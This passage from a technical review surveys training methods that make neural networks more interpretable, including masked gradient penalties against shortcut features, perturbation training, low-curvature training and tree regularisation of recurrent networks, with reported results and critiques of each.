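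In Decoy MNIST, a harder case, each image shows a handwritten digit with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, while the same network trained on digits without squares reached 96%. Penalising the network's gradients on the squares during training raised test accuracy on the decoy images to 96% as well.

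These tests are a good check on the penalty because they don't rely on gradients. Randomising a shade is a finite change, and the penalised network withstood it.

### Finding another explanation

When experts do not know which inputs are misleading, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks. The first is trained without a mask. They then mask, in each training example, every input whose gradient is at least about two thirds of the largest one, and train a second network, which has to rely on other inputs. The third network avoids the inputs used by either of the first two, and so on. An expert can then compare the networks and choose one.

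On the coloured images, the second network learned the other rule and the third did no better than guessing, since there were no more rules to learn. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the accuracy of a network trained without decoys, though later networks partly relied on the grey squares again. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, test accuracy was unstable from one network to the next.

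The procedure uses gradients to determine what the previous network relied on, so it has the same faults as they do. In the stored-bit network, which keeps the sign of its first input in a saturated state, the mask would cover the eleventh input and omit the first, which was the only one that mattered.

### Flat at the training points

The penalty constrains only the network's slopes at the training examples. Asthma, the motivating case, is a yes-or-no input, so the training data contain only the values 0 and 1. The function $3x^2-2x^3$ is flat at both values and rises from 0 to 1 between them. If a network responded to asthma in this way, the penalty would be zero, but the output would still depend on asthma as much as it did without the penalty.

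Suppose the first input to the stored-bit network is a hospital code, +1 or −1, that the network shouldn't use. The slope of the final state with respect to the code is $1.3\times10^{-15}$, so the penalty is only about $10^{-27}$ even with $\lambda_1=1{,}000$, yet changing the code flips the sign of the output. The penalty also pushes the weights in the wrong direction, because raising the recurrent weight from 3 to 4 lowers the slope to less than $10^{-22}$ but stores the bit more securely.

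A penalty that acts from the start of training could still work. As the recurrent weight grows from zero, the slope for the first input rises to about 0.04 just below a weight of 1, then falls. At the peak the penalty is about 1.6, more than twice the 0.69 by which the network can reduce its cross-entropy if it learns to tell two equally likely classes apart, so training in small steps from a small weight would probably not get past the peak. Retraining a finished network with the penalty would leave the fault in place.

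In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer feed-forward network to classify points in a plane, using a gradient penalty to discourage it from relying on the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes was nearly vertical close to every training point, but it curved in between, so the prediction still varied with the vertical coordinate. A strong penalty on the size of the weights straightened the boundary.

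They explain this using Gaussian processes, a way of fitting smooth functions in which a length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can vary. The simplest case has one training point, where the value is 1 and the slope in the forbidden direction is zero. At a distance $\delta$ in that direction, the fitted function is $e^{-\delta^2/2\ell^2}$. It is flat at the training point, but at $\delta=\ell$ it has fallen to 0.61. With $\ell=10$, it is still 0.995 at a distance of 1. The penalty therefore controls larger changes only if the function is smooth enough to carry the flatness outwards. (Their general theorem gives a lower bound on the variation. As printed it can't hold for all data, because if every label is zero the fitted function is zero everywhere.)

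Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, reports a related failure on a small two-dimensional problem. When the gradient penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training found places where the gradient could be zero, usually near the edge of the data, instead of finding a simpler boundary.

The good result on Decoy MNIST shows that this doesn't always happen. The grey squares had only ten shades in training, so a staircase-shaped function that was flat at each shade would have satisfied the penalty and kept the shortcut, but the small network evidently didn't learn one.

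### Changing the forbidden inputs during training

Heo and colleagues instead propose changing the masked inputs by finite amounts during training and still requiring the right answer. The simplest version adds random noise to these inputs. A stronger version searches, within a set range, for the change that most increases the loss.

They compared these methods on three image tasks. In their version of the decoy digits, the colour of one half of the image reveals the label, and the two halves randomly swap places. The plant images show healthy and diseased leaves against a background that ordinary networks exploit. In the skin images, coloured patches appear only next to harmless lesions. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the group of images with the lowest accuracy, such as harmless lesions without a patch.

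| Training | Decoy digits | Plants | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty helped in every case but left much of the problem unsolved. On the decoy digits, it shrank the slopes for the decoy half to a median size of 0.0023. But it also shrank the slopes for the digit itself, so the decoy slopes were still about a quarter as large as the digit slopes. Part of the failure is therefore excessive smoothing, which suppresses the useful inputs along with the forbidden ones. This part can be explained without assuming that the network is flat only at the training points.

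Random noise fails for a different reason: a linear model can average it away over many forbidden inputs. Suppose $D$ forbidden inputs each equal the label exactly, one permitted input equals the label plus an error of variance $1/K$, and training adds noise of variance 1 to each forbidden input. Heo and colleagues calculate that the model gives the forbidden inputs a total weight of $D/(D+K)$, which is 98% for 500 inputs and $K=10$. A gradient penalty limits those weights directly, which helps to explain why the combination did so well when half of every image was forbidden.

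The changes also have to be large enough to reach the other values that the hospital code can take. In the stored-bit network, moving the code from 1 to 0.9 has almost no effect, so training on changes of 0.1 would miss the network's dependence on it.

### Time series

*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the masked penalty to time series, but with integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient. This fixes the asthma example because, by completeness, the function that is flat at 0 and 1 gets an attribution of 1 at $x=1$ and is penalised. The change would also work in the stored-bit network if the software used enough points on the path.

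A gap remains when inputs are correlated. Let $u$ be forbidden and $v$ permitted, let them be equal throughout the training data, and let

$$f(u,v)=v+(u-v)^2.$$

The slope in $u$ is zero wherever $u=v$. The path from a baseline of $(0,0)$ to any training point stays on that line, so both the gradient and integrated gradients give $u$ a score of zero. But changing only the forbidden input $u$, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, changes the output from 0 to 1.

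Kraus and colleagues added misleading patterns to the training series of several public datasets and left them out of the test series. For a convolutional network that detects machine faults, accuracy on the test series was 0.99 without the pattern in training, 0.74 with it, and 0.93 with both the pattern and the penalty. For OFA, which adapts a pretrained language model to time series, the figures were 0.98, 0.53 and 0.98. On sleep recordings, the penalty raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 0.10 to 0.54, compared with 0.62 without the pattern.

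Some patterns, such as a hum at a constant frequency, have no position in time. Kraus and colleagues handle these by using a Fourier transform to split the attribution into frequencies and penalising the marked ones. When the sleep data contained both a local pattern and a misleading frequency, masking only one helped little because the network used the other. Accuracy was 0.24 with only the local pattern masked, 0.04 with only the frequency masked, and 0.48 with both masked.

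Their most realistic data come from a metal press. Some regions of the sensor curve vary with production speed, which doesn't affect whether a part is defective but was correlated with defects in the training data. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 0.66. Penalising gradients in two regions marked by an expert raised it to 0.78, but the new explanations highlighted other regions affected by speed. Marking four regions raised it to 0.82, still well below the 0.95 for data recorded at a single speed. A penalty can only remove shortcuts that someone has noticed, and removing one can make the model rely more on another.

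The method doesn't need much annotation. On the machine-fault data and a set of energy forecasts, annotating 5% of the series worked much better than annotating none, and results were only slightly worse when up to 10% of the annotations were wrong.

### Does the model rely on different inputs?

Better accuracy after such training doesn't prove that the network now uses the intended inputs. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) examined this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, using a Transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it with a loss that rewarded agreement between an attribution and the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. They then checked whether other attributions, not used in training, had also changed.

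Agreement in the table is the percentage chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. DecompX, one of the independent checks, traces each word's contribution through all the layers. The last column gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, on film reviews from a different source. "Joint" training adds the two losses, and "strict" training forces the explanation loss close to its minimum.

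| Training | Top-layer attention | Gradient times input | DecompX | F1 on other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.6 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Joint, guided by attention | 78.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Joint, guided by gradient times input | 44.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 91.1 |
| Strict, guided by attention | 87.6 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| Strict, guided by gradient times input | 63.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 75.8 |

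Guidance through attention more than doubled the agreement of the attention weights but left the agreement of the other two attributions unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network learned to satisfy the explanation loss in its top layer while lower layers kept using other words. Accuracy on the other reviews still rose slightly, so the improvement can't have come from greater reliance on the marked words.

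A loss on gradient times input was harder to satisfy superficially. Joint training barely changed the attribution. Strict training changed all the attributions, but the F1 score fell to 75.8 on average and varied widely between runs. Even then, agreement rose by 31 points for the attribution in the loss and by only 7 for DecompX, so part of the gain may again have been specific to the targeted attribution.

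The study doesn't contradict the results on Decoy MNIST, because the masked inputs there were useless by design, whereas an unmarked word in a review may be good evidence. A network that has to ignore such a word loses information. The check also compares attributions with one another. Replacing the unmarked words and measuring the change in output would test more directly whether the network relies on them.

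### Penalising every gradient

A mask of ones needs no expert. Drucker and Le Cun proposed a penalty of this sort in 1992 under the name double backpropagation, as a way to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used it against small changes designed to make a network misclassify an image. With $H$ for the cross-entropy, training minimises

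$$H(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x H(y,\hat y)\rVert^2 .$$

They tested convolutional networks on images of digits and letters. The penalised networks were the most resistant to large changes designed to fool other networks. Ross later wrote that the penalty also helped significantly against changes designed to fool the penalised network itself, though not quite as much as adversarial training, in which the network trains on such altered images.

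Eleven people took part in a test of whether penalised networks made more sensible mistakes. Each saw 30 images that had been altered until a network misread them, and chose the labels they found most and second most plausible. For handwritten digits, they agreed with the network's wrong answer 16.4% of the time if the network had been penalised and 2.0% if it hadn't. They found the mistake at least reasonable in 41.8% of cases with the penalty and 26.0% without it. For photographs of house numbers, they found 81.5% of mistakes reasonable with the penalty and 63.3% without it. The differences in reasonable mistakes narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.07$ and $0.08$).

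The participants judged altered images rather than heat maps. Ross and Doshi-Velez also found the gradients of penalised networks smoother and more intuitive, but they report this only as an impression.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, suggest a reason for this impression. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle$, the gradient is $z$, and the distance from an image $x$ to the boundary is

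$$\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

For an image of fixed size, this is largest when the gradient is proportional to the image. Robust classifiers therefore tend to have gradients that resemble their inputs. On ImageNet photographs, a stronger penalty increased both robustness and this resemblance. On handwritten digits the resemblance levelled off, and for individual images its link to robustness was weaker than the linear theory predicts.

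People find such maps easier to read because they can recognise the picture in them. But a recognisable outline of a dog is weak evidence that the map shows which parts of the dog the network used.

### Low curvature

Small gradients don't guarantee stable ones, because what makes an explanation fragile is how quickly the gradient turns, that is, the curvature. Halving a function halves both its gradient and its second derivatives but leaves its heat map unchanged after rescaling. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore measure curvature relative to the gradient:

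$$C(x)=\frac{\lVert\nabla^2 f(x)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a small step $\delta$, the relative change in the gradient is at most about $C(x)\lVert\delta\rVert$.

Penalising $C$ directly would be slow because it contains second derivatives, which training would have to differentiate again. Srinivas and colleagues prove an upper bound on $C$ that depends only on the curvature and steepness of each layer. They replace the ReLUs with smooth units whose sharpness is a trainable number. They also rescale the weights so that no convolutional or fully connected layer can amplify a change in its input, and cap how much the normalisation layers can amplify one. The penalty applies only to the sharpness and the caps, so it doesn't require a second backward pass.

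The table shows their results for an 18-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attack could change each image by a total length of 0.2.

| Training | Gradient size | Curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% | 100 |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% | 17.7% | 160 |
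| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% | 270 |
| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% | 500 |

Low-curvature training alone hardly helped against attacks, because it left the gradients as large as before. Combined with the gradient penalty, it made the gradients about ten times as stable under random noise as those of the standard network, with almost no loss of accuracy. The gradient penalty alone also reduced curvature, which Srinivas and colleagues hadn't expected.

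They also found that the gradients of the loss were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, with or without the gradient penalty. Part of this gap has a harmless explanation. When a network classifies a training image confidently and correctly, the gradient of the loss is small even if the class scores are still sensitive to the input. But the gap also means that small gradients at the training points, where the penalty is applied, are poor evidence of small gradients elsewhere.

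The masked penalty thus addresses the misuse of particular features, while the uniform penalty and low curvature address fragility. A network with very stable gradients can still diagnose patients from a hospital code. None of these methods reveals a global trend. By Taylor's theorem, the error of a straight-line prediction is at most $\tfrac12C\lVert\delta\rVert$ times the largest change that the gradient predicts for a step of that length. If the average curvatures in the table are typical, the error is guaranteed to stay below 10% of that change for steps of up to 0.0007 in the standard network and 0.008 in the best one. Two different photographs are more than a thousand times further apart than that. The prediction may stay accurate over much longer steps in practice, but checking this requires running the network over the range of interest.

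### Recurrent networks

None of the experiments above trained a recurrent network, and Srinivas and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover recurrent layers. If it were extended to them so that no step could amplify a change, a unit like the one that stores the bit would have a recurrent weight of at most 1. It would then have only one resting state, so it couldn't hold a bit securely, and its gradients would be stable partly because its memory had faded.

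The masked penalty carries over to recurrent networks more easily when the mask forbids a feature than when it forbids a time step. A feature has its own input weights, which training can set to zero for every step, but all time steps share the same weights. In the network $h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+x_t$ with 50 steps, the slope for the first input is $a^{49}$, and the only way to reduce it is to lower $a$. Halving this slope also cuts the slope for the 25th input, which the mask doesn't forbid, by 30%. An LSTM could avoid this by closing its input gate at the forbidden step, but only if something in the input or the state identifies the step.

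The penalty also makes training slower, because the loss already contains a derivative and training must differentiate it again. Ross and Doshi-Velez measured slightly more than twice the time per batch, and Srinivas and colleagues measured 2.7 times the time per epoch. Ordinary training of a recurrent network goes through the sequence once forwards and once backwards. With the penalty, training computes the input gradient in a backward pass and then differentiates through both passes, so a sequence of 1,000 steps requires about 4,000 consecutive steps of computation instead of 2,000. The software must also keep the intermediate results of both passes in memory, and Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that some software doesn't support second derivatives for every operation. Using integrated gradients multiplies the work by the number of points on the path, though the points can be computed in parallel.

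Long sequences also make the penalty unstable. Because the penalty squares the slope, it vanishes or explodes twice as fast as the gradient does. In the same network with $a=1.1$, the slope for the first input is 107, its square is about 11,400, and the derivative of that square with respect to $a$ is about a million. With $a=0.9$, that derivative is 0.004. A single value of $\lambda_1$ can't suit both cases, or both ends of a long sequence.

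## Training experiments: recurrent networks that a small decision tree can summarise

In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) train a network so that a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, can reproduce most of its predictions over a whole dataset. They developed this method, called tree regularisation, mainly for recurrent networks. Gradient penalties, by contrast, act on a network's slopes at the training points.

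Their reason is that a list of important features doesn't let a person work out a prediction. A doctor who learns that respiratory rate and blood oxygen matter still doesn't know which values would make the network predict that a patient needs a ventilator. With a small tree, the doctor can answer its questions one by one to reach a prediction.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, from 1995, among the early methods for fitting a decision tree to a trained network. But a network trained only for accuracy may not behave like any small tree. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), ordinary trees fitted to a network's outputs around single inputs matched the network less closely as it gained layers. Wu and colleagues observe that many different networks reach similar accuracy, so they look for one that a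 small tree can approximate.

### From predictions to a penalty

For a network with weights $W$, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the network on the training data and round each output to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts these answers, not the true labels, from the inputs, and prune branches that don't help on separate validation data.
3. Count the questions each example has to pass through in the tree, and take the average.

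The result is the average path length,

$$\Omega(W)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{depth}(T_W,x_n),$$

where $T_W$ is the fitted tree. If one question settles 80% of cases and the rest need three, the average is 1.4, even though the tree contains four questions. Wu and colleagues prefer this to counting all the questions, which would penalise a tree that is simple for most patients and complicated for a few.

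Training can't use $\Omega$ directly. A tiny change in the weights usually flips none of the rounded predictions, so the tree stays the same and the derivative is zero. When a prediction does flip, the path length can jump. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second small network, $\hat\Omega$, to estimate the path length from the weights, and minimise

$$\sum_n \mathrm{loss}(y_n,\hat y_n)+\lambda\,\hat\Omega(W).$$

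The estimator learns from pairs of weight vectors and their true path lengths. Most pairs come from recent training steps, and the researchers add others using random weight vectors and weights from unpenalised networks. They retrain the estimator regularly because old examples become less relevant as the weights change.

### Accuracy against path length

The recurrent networks were GRUs that made a prediction at every time step. The synthetic task had 14 yes-or-no features. Seven came from a process that switches between five hidden states, and seven came from an unrelated process. The label was positive only when the first process was in its first state and its first feature was on. The real tasks were to predict five outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis, 15 outcomes for people with HIV, and whether a moment of recorded speech contains a stop consonant such as "b" or "g".

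The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), with the average path length in brackets. For sepsis and HIV, the path length is a sum over several outcomes, each with its own tree. The large GRUs had 20 units on the synthetic task, 75 on speech and 100 on the other tasks.

| Model | Synthetic | Sepsis: ventilation | HIV: mortality | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained alone | 0.921 (29) | 0.851 (76) | 0.760 (62) | 0.867 (59) |
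| Large GRU, no penalty | 0.934 (37) | 0.878 (94) | 0.822 (67) | 0.962 (69) |
| Large GRU, mild tree penalty | 0.944 (22) | 0.881 (61) | 0.818 (54) | 0.929 (47) |
| Large GRU, strong tree penalty | 0.906 (9) | 0.834 (48) | 0.758 (24) | 0.900 (28) |
| Large GRU, very strong tree penalty | 0.828 (3) | 0.675 (26) | 0.752 (15) | 0.708 (17) |
| GRU with 5 units, no penalty | 0.948 (26) | 0.880 (45) | 0.681 (58) | 0.945 (49) |

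A mild penalty shortened the paths considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, except on the speech task. There, the strongly penalised GRU still beat the decision tree trained alone, with a path length less than half the tree's.

Wu and colleagues also compared the tree penalty with L1 and L2 penalties, which push the weights towards zero. At the same short path lengths, the tree penalty gave a higher AUC than L1 or L2, by 0.05 to 0.1 on sepsis and speech and by 0.03 to 0.15 for predicting dangerously low immune cell counts in HIV. On the synthetic task, the GRU trained with the tree penalty reached an AUC near 0.9 with a path length of 10, while GRUs trained with the other two penalties needed a path length of more than 25.

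Wu and colleagues don't discuss the last row of the table, which is a tougher comparison. On sepsis, a GRU with only five units and no penalty was more accurate than the strongly penalised network and had slightly shorter paths. On speech, it beat the mildly penalised network at nearly the same path length. Making the network smaller can achieve some of what the penalty does. But the small GRU was much less accurate on HIV, and it didn't produce the very short paths that the penalty produced on speech.

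### How far to trust the tree

The AUCs given for the GRUs measure the performance of the networks themselves. Wu and colleagues don't report how accurate the mimicking trees are, only how often their predictions match the networks' on test examples: 88% on the synthetic task, 85% on speech, 81% to 93% on the sepsis outcomes and 84% to 93% on the HIV outcomes.

These figures need a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. If a network predicts death for 10% of patients, a tree that always predicts survival agrees with it 90% of the time. Even when agreement is high, the tree can also miss the cases in which the network is better than a simple model. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model closely matched a network's predictions of medical costs but was worse at predicting the actual costs. Wu and colleagues don't aim for perfect agreement, because they want the network to handle difficult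 cases that a small tree can't.

### What a tree can show

A decision tree gives thresholds and the predictions on either side of them. For example, a network could compute the wobbling function from the mathematical arguments, $x+0.2\sin(20x)$, and output "yes" when the result exceeds 0.5. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best tree with one split predicts "yes" when $x$ is above 0.60. It matches the network on 89% of inputs and correctly shows that high values lead to "yes", although the slope is negative at many points. It misses a narrow band of "yes" outputs between 0.35 and 0.46.

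The clinical trees also showed how features combine. A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because it used respiratory rate and measures of oxygen and carbon dioxide, which all reflect how well a patient is breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the records. A gradient for one young patient would show how predicted mortality changes with organ failure near that patient's values, but not the contrast between the two groups.

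However, agreement was also lowest for death in hospital, at 81% in a 50-unit GRU. Before concluding that the network has learned something odd, one should check that it makes the same predictions as the tree for the patients in those branches.

The tree describes the network only on the kind of data used to fit it. The two forecasters that agree on every input in a correlated series would produce the same tree, although their gradients differ. That tree is useful for summarising their behaviour on normal data, but it can't show how either would respond to a faulty sensor.

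### Memory outside the tree

For recurrent networks, the most serious limitation is that the tree receives only the current time step's inputs, while the network also uses its hidden state. In the stored-bit network, the first input determines the sign of every later state, and all later inputs are zero. A tree fitted to the later steps therefore has no differences in input to split on and always gives the same answer. If both signs are equally common, it agrees with the network only half the time. The penalty measures the tree's size and not its errors, so the tree's path length of zero would give this network the best possible score for simplicity.

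The synthetic task has a milder version of the problem. With a strong penalty, the tree predicted a positive label if the first and fourth features were on and the fifth was off. Wu and colleagues consider this consistent with the true rule, because in the first hidden state each of the first four features is on half the time and the fifth is always off. But if the features vary independently within a state, the fourth is off in half of the positive steps, and the tree misses all of these. A recurrent network could use earlier steps to identify the hidden state without relying on the fourth feature.

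Wu and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which a hidden Markov model, a simpler model with a fixed list of states, makes the basic prediction and a GRU corrects it. For ventilation, the hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with a path length of 28, compared with 60 for a GRU alone. The tree summarises only the GRU's correction, so a reader also has to understand the hidden Markov model.

A finite automaton can summarise the network's memory. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds one by recording the network's hidden state after each input sequence, drawing an arrow for each possible next symbol, and merging states that the network no longer distinguishes. One task was to report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. An automaton with two states solves this exactly, while a decision tree that receives only the latest symbol can do no better than chance on long random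 sequences. Automata traditionally need a short list of possible symbols, but measurements such as blood pressure can take too many values to list this way. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) developed a method for very large or infinite sets of inputs.

### Cost, stability and the regional version

On speech data, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 2,117 seconds for an ordinary 10-unit GRU and 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty. Retraining the estimator only every 25 epochs reduced the average to 2,191 seconds. On sepsis data, the time rose from 822 to 2,015 seconds when the epoch included training the estimator, so the paper's claim that training takes less than twice as long as usual depends on infrequent retraining.

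The estimator's size is a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues expect it to be much smaller than the main network, but it takes all of that network's weights as input. The 100-unit GRU for sepsis has 41,400 weights, so an estimator with 25 hidden units needs more than a million weights. For a network with a billion weights, the same design would need 25 billion.

The researchers' accounts of stability also differ. In 2017 they reported that seven of ten strongly penalised runs on the synthetic task gave trees with the same structure. But in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) wrote that the estimator was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions, which made the method "unreliable". Adding mixtures of recent weight vectors to the estimator's training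 data and removing randomness from the tree fitting greatly reduced its error. Stricter pruning also helped.

The extension fits a separate tree for each region of the data, such as patients in surgical and medical units, and experts choose the regions. A single tree may have to be large or inaccurate if different rules apply to different patients. Penalising the sum of the trees' path lengths can reduce an easy region to one constant answer while a hard region stays complicated, so the new penalty concentrates on the most complex regions. On an artificial problem with five regions, replacing a single-tree penalty with the new one raised accuracy from 0.845 to 0.931 and the average path length from 6.3 to 8.2.

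The longer account, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), describes how doctors used the regional trees. An intensive care specialist found that the regions matched his own categories of patients, and suggested new ones. Agreement between trees and networks averaged 89%. These experiments used feed-forward networks, so they don't test whether regions help with memory.

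*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) goes further towards local explanations by penalising a network when a linear model fits its outputs poorly in a neighbourhood of a training point. Unlike a penalty on the gradient, this one covers finite changes to the input, but the user still gets a separate explanation for each input.

### Other routes to a readable summary

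Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, avoid the estimator altogether. Each question in an ordinary tree concerns one feature, so they push most weights to zero, which makes each unit depend on few inputs. A second term encourages the units in a layer to use different inputs:

$$\lambda_1\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_l\lVert W_l^{\top}W_l-I\rVert_1,$$

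where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Training can differentiate this penalty directly. Schaaf and colleagues report simpler models and higher agreement than with other penalties, but only for feed-forward networks. The estimator remained in use elsewhere: *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) uses one to penalise tree depth in a model that assesses the stability of power grids, and stresses that the penalty works only if the estimates are accurate.

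In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) convert a trained network into a tree with identical outputs, but such exact trees are rarely readable. The tree tests whether each ReLU unit is active, so every added unit doubles the number of possible branches, and each test can combine all the features. The theory includes recurrent networks, but the conversion is exact only for piecewise-linear units, so the sigmoid and tanh functions in a GRU need an approximation. Each final branch holds a linear formula whose coefficients are the gradient, in that region, of the network's output before any final nonlinear function. Because the trees can be too complex to understand, Monke and colleagues reduce them to feature importance scores, the kind of list that Wu and colleagues wanted to replace.

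A small tree may be harder to read than its path length suggests. Wu and colleagues consider paths of up to 25 questions short enough to follow by hand, but *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) argues that even a tree with only five questions is harder to understand than a compact formula, because the reader has to trace each path separately.
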